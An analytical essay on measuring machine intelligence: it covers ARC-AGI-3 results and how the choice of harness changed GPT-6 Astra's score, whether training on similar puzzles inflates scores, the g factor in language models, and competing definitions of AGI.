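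Even so, this human baseline is stronger than many others. *VISTA* (2026) describes another collection of games, GameWorld, whose human results come from two graduate students in computer science.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played the public environments. Its 144 successful runs average about 950 actions each and include mistaken ideas that players later revised. Researchers can use the recordings to study how people work out the rules, but not how often people fail, because the recordings include only successes. They are also a poor measure of efficiency, because players were told to describe their thoughts in detail rather than hurry.

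### From under 1% to 62.7%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best AI score, 0.37%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The baseline for these scores was the second-best of ten people. In the revised April results, which used the easier median baseline, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. With scores this low, a few levels can decide the order, so the order is very weak evidence of which model was more capable.

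An earlier competition, held in the summer of 2025, shows why the scoring penalises wasted moves. The winning program scored 12.58% on three hidden environments by learning which actions changed the picture and trying as many of them as it could. It could find some solutions this way without understanding the goal. Its score isn't directly comparable with the later ones, but it suggests that persistent searching could make some progress even when reasoning models made almost none.

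The next models also scored below 1%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, up from a best score of 0.50% about six months earlier.

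ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the same model scored 99.9% on the same environments. The difference in scores came from the harness.

### One model, two harnesses

With the *Standard harness*, a model starts each turn with the notes that it chose to carry forward. Its private reasoning from earlier turns is gone. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between turns and compacts the record when it grows too long. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both, with different amounts of reasoning before each move:

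| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than any change in reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

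In the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little reasoning. When it could not think privately, it may have written its thoughts into its visible notes, and so kept them for the next turn. ARC Prize doesn't give this explanation, but if it is correct, the low scores in the Standard harness partly reflect forgetting.

A harness can raise a score by fitting the system to the environment or by removing an obstacle. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public environments by replaying the moves of human players, so all the skill comes from those players. At the opposite extreme, a harness that only let a model read its own earlier notes would contain nothing about the games except what the model had worked out.

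Researchers at Duke University built a harness that falls between these extremes. ARC Prize gave them three public environments and later tested the harness on the others. In a variant of one environment, TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to unseen environments. However, TR87 was not one of the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness may have helped in some new environments and not others. The result still shows that people's choices about a harness can fit it to certain games.

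The Provider Adapter is much more like a notebook than a recording. Chollet makes a similar distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test.

OpenAI had already argued for these settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one public environment, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and compact the record. With the same settings, it scored 38.3% across the public environments, which isn't comparable with its official 7.8% because the private environments are harder.

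Suppose the mathematician in the forest forgot everything each night except what she had written on a sheet of paper. She might starve because she could not solve the problems of the forest, or because she had not written down where she set her snares. If she did well once her memory returned, we would conclude that forgetting had hidden her ability, not that her memory had supplied knowledge of the forest. Most of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% probably has the same explanation.

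The adapter may still provide a different kind of fit, because OpenAI designed its features around its own models. Another company's model might benefit less from them, just as a rat benefits less than a pigeon from a key designed for pecking. The 99.9% therefore measures the model and memory system together. TNW admits that its coverage compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the same harness, the comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

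*On the universal definition of intelligence* warns that "memory" means different things in people and machines, since nobody can install more of it in a person. Whether the adapter's memory counts as part of the model's intelligence or as equipment depends on the comparison. The people in ARC Prize's tests used their ordinary memories, so the Provider Adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing GPT-6 Astra with them. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. It also tests the useful ability to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the environments with this harness.

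With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this effectively human parity in a comment that OpenAI published at the model's launch. But the model cost far more than people did. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 environments, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each environment they attempted, before bonuses.

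ARC Prize also tested the model in a harness that let it write and run programs. In the maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. This shows it can make useful tools for an unfamiliar environment, but the people tested had no computer to program, so this result shouldn't be compared with theirs.

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which appears in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking based on users' votes. ARC-AGI-3 could hardly show whether the newer model is better at learning new games, because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement.

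### Whether training prepared the models

Even a fair harness doesn't show how a model acquired its ability. The model may have become better at learning new games in general, or its developer may have trained it on many games of this type. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems specially prepared for its tests, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

ARC Prize has reason to suspect that models had trained on material similar to its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles instead of games. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated the number 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although ARC Prize's instructions mentioned neither the test nor its colour code. The model had probably seen many similar puzzles. ARC Prize describes how a company could go further by asking a model to invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions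 of such puzzles, very few new ones would differ much from those the model had practised.

ARC-AGI-3's private environments are deliberately unlike its 25 public ones, so training on those would not be enough to do well, though training on thousands of varied puzzle games might be. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. In an independent check on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3.

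The results on individual games are more informative than the average. On a Witness puzzle built around common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzle games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The pattern resembles the results with ciphers and base nine, where a model did better when the kind of solution was familiar. But one private test with a few games is limited evidence, and ARC Prize attributed the model's score to stronger reasoning.

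Nobody has published a comparable check of GPT-6 Astra's training, but the model's notes give some evidence that it worked things out during play. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. It is hard to explain these notes as the recall of a memorized answer, although practice with other games could have taught the model that such notes are useful. Such practice is a problem only if the resulting skill does not extend beyond similar games. People also bring experience of video games to the test, and ARC Prize did not limit its human testers to those without it.

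ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. It says that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format and that its rules and goals are fixed, unlike those of the real world. Once an agent has learned a level's rules, it can rely on them, whereas the mathematician's hares may move away when it snows.

### Achievement and intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define intelligence, in people and machines, as the maximum capacity to complete novel goals successfully. They argue that if developers train a system on the kind of task they later use to test it, a good score shows achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. A student who has worked through 500 practice exams may be very intelligent, but her score on the next one is mainly evidence of what she has learned.

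A test score can be evidence of achievement, intelligence or both. GPT-4's near-perfect sums in base ten are mostly evidence of achievement, because it trained on huge amounts of ordinary arithmetic. Its results in other bases are lower but are better evidence of intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is also evidence of intelligence, to the extent that the private environments were new to it.

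No task is new in every respect, so a sharp boundary between reasoning and knowledge would be unrealistic. The ARC-AGI-3 paper comes close to drawing one when it says that AI models' reasoning is tied to what they know, while human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a domain. The claim about humans is too strong. Burke and Wills, for example, could not work out by reasoning how to eat nardoo safely. Human reasoning looks independent of knowledge in ARC-AGI-3 partly because the designers removed everything that requires knowledge most people lack.

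### Why scores on different tests rise together

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for an AI counterpart of the g factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests covering reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the researchers found a strong general factor. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, although each increase in size helped less than the one before.

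Ilić and Gignac suggest that the models may share an underlying efficiency at processing information, as people may. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement.

Shared training could produce such a factor without any common ability. Suppose a model's score in law depends only on how many pages about law it was trained on, and its score in chemistry only on how many pages about chemistry. A small company trains its model on a million pages of each subject, and a large company uses 50 million of each. The large company's model will do better in both. Across many companies of different sizes, the scores will correlate strongly, although nothing a model learns about law helps it with chemistry.

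The Kenyan children had to divide their time between schoolwork and learning about medicinal plants, but a company with more money can buy more training in everything. It also has a commercial reason to prepare its models for all the well-known tests. In addition, many published models are adapted from a few others, so 591 models may include far fewer than 591 independent cases.

Game-playing programs showed a weak general factor or none, and they had not all learned from the same enormous collection of text. This is some evidence for the same conclusion, but the programs also used very different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared training.

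A better test would compare models that had the same amount and kind of training but different designs. If the models that were better at law were still better at chemistry, the amount of training could not be the whole explanation. Researchers could also check whether the general factor predicts success on tasks that no developer has prepared for. Early results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it might predict very little, since the leading models of March 2026 did extremely well on many familiar tests but scored below 1% on this one. Claude Opus 5 later matched the best earlier scores on the two older ARC tests but scored almost four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3. The older tests may have become too easy to separate the best models.

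Even if larger models did better in new environments, as predicted, the reason would be unclear. Their training might have taught them a better way to learn, or it might have covered more of the world and left fewer environments that were really new to them.

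## What the evidence means for definitions of general AI

Many AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, but researchers disagree about what "general" should mean and even whether it describes humans. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

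Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of task it learns. But he called brains "extremely general" and compared them to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He argued that such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

### What a mind could learn with unlimited time

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider it far from obvious that brains are approximate Turing machines, but think it would not matter if they were, because real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind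 spots.

For example, suppose the task is to label every possible row of 20 lights, each on or off, as good or bad. There are about a million rows (2²⁰), so the number of ways to label them is 2 multiplied by itself about a million times. Only a tiny fraction of these labellings follow a useful pattern, and a person could learn any of the others only by memorising about a million answers.

The claim is correct, but it applies equally to any machine anyone could build. A fly and a physicist can both learn only a minute fraction of all possible tasks, but the physicist is still less narrow than the fly.

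Hassabis's argument also applies to too many things. An ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could compute anything computable, but few people would call it generally intelligent for that reason. A machine that can run the right program for a task may not be able to find that program. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Kenny Easwaran adds that a universal machine usually carries out another machine's procedure much more slowly than that machine does, which could make it much less intelligent. The mathematician in the forest has to learn how to survive before she freezes or starves, so the ability to learn anything given enough time doesn't help her.

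LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree more about which tasks and limits "general" should take into account than about what people can do. Their disagreement also doesn't determine how close AI is to human intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that LeCun did not think large language models would lead to it.

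### Whether losing at chess shows a narrow mind

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a human limit is chess. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever, loses to computer programs that are not very hard to write. The paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards and that humans in general are bad at it.

This shows that human ability at chess has a low limit, but it doesn't show that humans can learn only a few kinds of task. Similarly, a decathlete who would lose all ten events to specialists is still a more general athlete than any of them.

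LeCun's own explanation on the podcast was that people lack the memory and speed to search through enough sequences of moves. If a player has 30 possible moves in every position, looking four moves ahead means checking 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. A person checking one a second would need more than nine days, while a computer checking a million a second would need less than one second. A completely unspecialised mind working at human speed would have the same trouble, so Carlsen's defeat is better evidence of limited speed and memory than of specialisation.

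Humans wrote the chess programs that beat Magnus Carlsen. If human ability includes what people can do with machines they have built, humans are superb at chess and his defeat isn't evidence against human generality. If it excludes those machines, his defeat counts, but aeroplanes and submarines can't count as evidence for human generality. Either rule is defensible as long as both sides apply it to chess and to flight. Writing a chess program is also a different achievement from playing well, because it shows that people can reason about a task they perform badly and find a way round their limits.

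Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that natural selection made people good at what survival required, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess proved much easier to program. This contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is good evidence that people misjudge how difficult tasks are, but much weaker evidence about how many tasks they can learn. Hassabis starts from the same history and is impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

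Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but the paper does not define that range independently of what people have proved able to learn. If calculus and plumbing fall inside it because people have mastered them, no new skill could count against the claim. This gap is awkward for Goldfeder and colleagues because they accuse their opponents of circular reasoning for defining generality in human terms and then presenting humans as the best example of it.

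### Falcons, whales and people in machines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, makes the opposing case in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the ocean. Neither animal could survive doing what the other does, but humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Humans had no special instincts for this, and their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

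The institute accepts that unaided people cannot match the best chess programs and that human intelligence is not universal. It treats generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could play only chess, while variants of the method behind AlphaGo also learned to play excellent chess and Atari games. Humans can learn far more than those systems.

The falcon and the whale are poor examples of narrow minds, because their bodies could not survive in the wrong environment however clever they were. Comparing them with humans also sets one animal against the accumulated work of many people, which Boyd, Richerson and Henrich would credit more to culture than to individual intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) takes a more mixed view, attributing humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, to language together with invention, complex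 inference, embodiment and self-awareness.

A pilot who retrains to work on a submarine is a better example of one general mind. Other people supply the machines and the lessons, but she learns both jobs with the same brain, and neither job existed for her ancestors. This is evidence that one person can learn a wide range of things with help, but not that she could have invented either machine.

The institute proposes to judge generality by how much something learns, not by how much it knows. In its example, Alice and Beth have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. If the town has ten places that matter, including their homes, there are 90 possible one-way trips between them. Alice may know only the 18 that start or end at her home, while Beth can work out all 90. Alice could still score higher on a test of her usual trips, because she may be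 faster on them. The institute admits that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, so it can't specify how many unfamiliar trips such a test should include or how much each should count.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues also want to judge systems by what they can learn, so the two sides agree more than it appears from their arguments about chess. They propose replacing AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). A system with SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could learn useful tasks they can't. They propose measuring SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

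Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the usual definitions of AGI fail at least one of these requirements. For example, they reject Legg and Hutter's definition because no finite system could perform well in every computable environment. They also appeal to the no free lunch theorem, but this objection fails because Legg and Hutter don't weight all environments equally.

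Speed of learning measures adaptability only if the examiner can separate learning from existing skill. If we timed how long the bear and the mathematician took to become competent in the forest, the bear would score better without learning anything. Goldfeder and colleagues describe Chollet's definition as the closest to theirs, but their measure doesn't correct for existing skill as his does.

They also recommend giving systems extensive general knowledge in advance through *self-supervised learning*, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data. This is sensible if the aim is to build a useful machine, but it makes learning speed harder to interpret. A system may learn a new task quickly only because its developers prepared it for similar ones.

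A definition that refers to speed also has to say what "speed" means. Suppose one system learns a game in an hour on 10,000 chips, and another takes 100 hours on ten chips. The first is 100 times faster in elapsed time, but the second uses a tenth of the computation (1,000 chip-hours against 10,000).

The definition also leaves "utility" undefined. Goldfeder and colleagues included the word to exclude endless useless tasks. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards, and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. But the choice can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system learns a new drug design task in one day and a new nursing task in 100 days, while another takes 20 days for each. The second system learns faster on average if the tasks count equally (20 days against 50.5), but the first learns faster if drug design has 90% of the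 weight (10.9 days against 20).

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system for folding proteins should not also fold laundry, because a specialist is likely to do each job better. This is a good reason to build specialised products, but the system that learns could still be general. In Chollet's terms, one broad learning system could produce many narrow skill programs.

The paper also expresses doubt that language models are the best route to fast adaptation, partly because their errors accumulate. If every step has an independent 1% chance of error, a 100-step sequence contains no errors only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that a model never notices and corrects a mistake. Language models have since run a simulated business for a year and learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so accumulating errors evidently do not always make them fail.

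### Three definitions of AGI

Other definitions make different assumptions about environments and preparation. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment article in Nature, starts from a definition of general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

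| Definition | Environments | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten mental abilities | Knowledge counts towards the score, but training on the test questions should not |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all human cognitive tasks | Needing far more training than a person does not disqualify a system |
| OpenAI's charter | Most paid work | The definition sets no limit |

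Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human mental abilities, and give each 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. It scored seven out of ten for reasoning about new problems and zero for storing new long-term memories.

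Both models are now old, but The Decoder later reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, still considered learning from experience a missing ability. He also said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI.

A total score can hide such a gap. A system with perfect scores in nine areas and no long-term memory would get 90%, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes making weak areas count more in the total. One way is to use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 would then get a total of zero because its memory score is zero. Neither total is the g factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about AGI has largely ignored research on human intelligence tests, which had already defined "general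 intelligence".

A human standard can also be stricter than it sounds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, and one of its profiles is a system that beats the median person on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would beat the median on all of them. Human scores tend to rise and fall together, so the actual number would be higher, but probably far fewer than half of people would qualify.

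Chen and colleagues argue that AI has already reached human-level general intelligence. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they distinguish three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. They think that the best language models have reached the first two levels and that few humans reach the third.

Critics often object that language models need far more data than children. Daily Nous quotes the article's reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as a master who took one. The two are equally good at chess, but the one who learned it in a year would probably learn an unfamiliar game faster. Chen and colleagues defend a definition based on present ability, while Goldfeder and colleagues want one based on adaptability, so a system could do well on one definition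 and badly on the other.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a deeper objection in the comments on Daily Nous. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he would give a giant table of answers no credit for intelligence, however good its output. He argues that how a system produces its answers matters, just as we would judge a person's answers differently if she had been using a phone. Maudlin is right that this is relevant evidence, and considering it is not simply bias against machines. But it does not prove that language models lack intelligence, since they can handle some tasks whose answers they could not have stored.

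Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human abilities, yet accuse others of favouring humans when they say it requires a body. If human tasks set the standard, skilled movement may belong in it. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that Chen and colleagues' article moves from general intelligence to AGI as if they were the same thing.

The definition in OpenAI's charter concerns results at work, however a system achieves them. That suits someone who wants to know which jobs AI might take over, but it makes the environment change with the economy. If machines made translation almost free, it might no longer be an economically valuable task, and the test would change. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the definition fails because it covers only some tasks and because the tasks to test would keep multiplying. The second objection also applies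 to SAI, since nobody can test how fast a system learns every task humans can do.

Earning money is even weaker evidence of general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. They also treat survival separately from AGI, using the term *Self-Sustaining AI* for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Such a system could arrive before or after AGI.

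### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that evaluators measure generality instead of intelligence. They found that a model with a higher score on the older ARC-AGI puzzles did not necessarily do better on LMArena, a ranking based on people's preferences. This shows that the puzzles are a poor guide to what users like, but they could still measure intelligence. The Kenyan children's knowledge of herbs likewise didn't show that school tests measured nothing.

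Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks. For a finite set of tasks, this is

*E*(*M*) = Σ *Q*(*t*) × *f*(*M*, *t*),

where *Q*(*t*) is the probability of task *t* and *f*(*M*, *t*) is how well model *M* does it, from 0 to 1. Like Goertzel's *p*, *Q* is a choice, and existing fit counts in full.

Dhar and colleagues give the example of three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot on all three sports, and it learns to switch between them. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and can't find one that meets the sports' conflicting demands. They conclude that an evaluator can aim for generality without assuming a fixed list of tasks or a hidden trait called intelligence.

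The example mostly shows the value of preparation, because the first robot had practised polo and the second had not. Testing both robots on a sport that neither had practised, such as water polo, would be more informative. The third engineer's failure is also an assumption of the story, not the result of an experiment.

Like Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can mislead. They therefore plot each model's success against task difficulty, calculate the spread *S* of the successes, and use 1/*S* as a second measure of generality. However, this measure can give a more capable model a lower score. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 4. The second solves everything the first does and more, but its generality score is eight times lower because its successes cover a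 wider range of difficulty.

Averaging over more independent tasks makes the estimate more reliable. With 100 tasks instead of one, the error falls to about a tenth. This helps only if the tasks come from the right distribution. A thousand tests in the bear's own forest would give a very precise estimate of how well it lives there, but no information about how well it would live in the city.

Dhar and colleagues are right that a buyer who knows which tasks a model will face can compare models without deciding which is more intelligent. But the buyer may also need to know how a model will perform when the tasks change. An average score on the old tasks can't distinguish a model that learns from one whose developers prepared it for everything in the test.

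*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes generality from adaptivity. People can prompt a large model with fixed parameters into many roles, so it can be general without being adaptive. The paper proposes measuring adaptivity by the number of *hyperparameters*, or settings for learning, that humans have to choose for each task, with fewer indicating more adaptivity. This counts one kind of outside help, but the paper describes the measure as crude. Developers could lower the number by fixing the settings before training, and one well-chosen setting may help more than ten trivial ones.

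### Five questions about one definition

Suppose a company announces that its new model has scored 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. To interpret this or any other claim that a system has AGI, we need to know which environments the claim covers, what the system had already encountered, what tools and help it had, what resources it used and how long it had to adapt.

Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, the environments would be tests of ten mental abilities, with no physical work. The sample questions are in English, and some reflect American schooling, such as one about the goals of the civil rights movement. A Yup'ik teenager who can cross the tundra by dog sled might do badly on them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples aren't culturally neutral, so a perfect score would partly reflect fit to one society's education.

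The model would also have seen much of the material in training. That is fair for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, since an educated adult has studied them for years at school. Prior exposure matters more for reasoning, which is supposed to be tested with new problems. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions or using similar ones to catch models that have trained on the test. This would reveal memorised answers but not practice on thousands of puzzles of the same kind, so the company would have to disclose what the model had trained on.

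Tools could raise the score without improving the abilities the tests are meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds such as searching the web to make up for unreliable recall "capability contortions". Yet they suggest that long-term memory could be an added module that adjusts the model's parameters. A model that kept the same information in written notes might get no credit for remembering it, even if it used the notes equally well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves unclear whether prompted performance is enough. A person who has to break a job into suitable questions first has done part of the work.

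Hendrycks and colleagues define general AI by a score that hardly depends on resources. Speed makes up 10% of the score, but the definition sets no limit on money or computing power, so a model that cost $300 per question could score the same as one that cost a cent. They use another term, *Replacement AI*, for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

The time allowed for adapting may matter most. Some of the tests require learning, such as working out an unstated rule from feedback or recalling a story. But a model could pass them and still lack Amundsen's ability to master an unfamiliar way of life over two winters. The company could test for this by giving the model and a group of well-educated adults the same unfamiliar job, with the same teachers and tools, and comparing their progress after several months.
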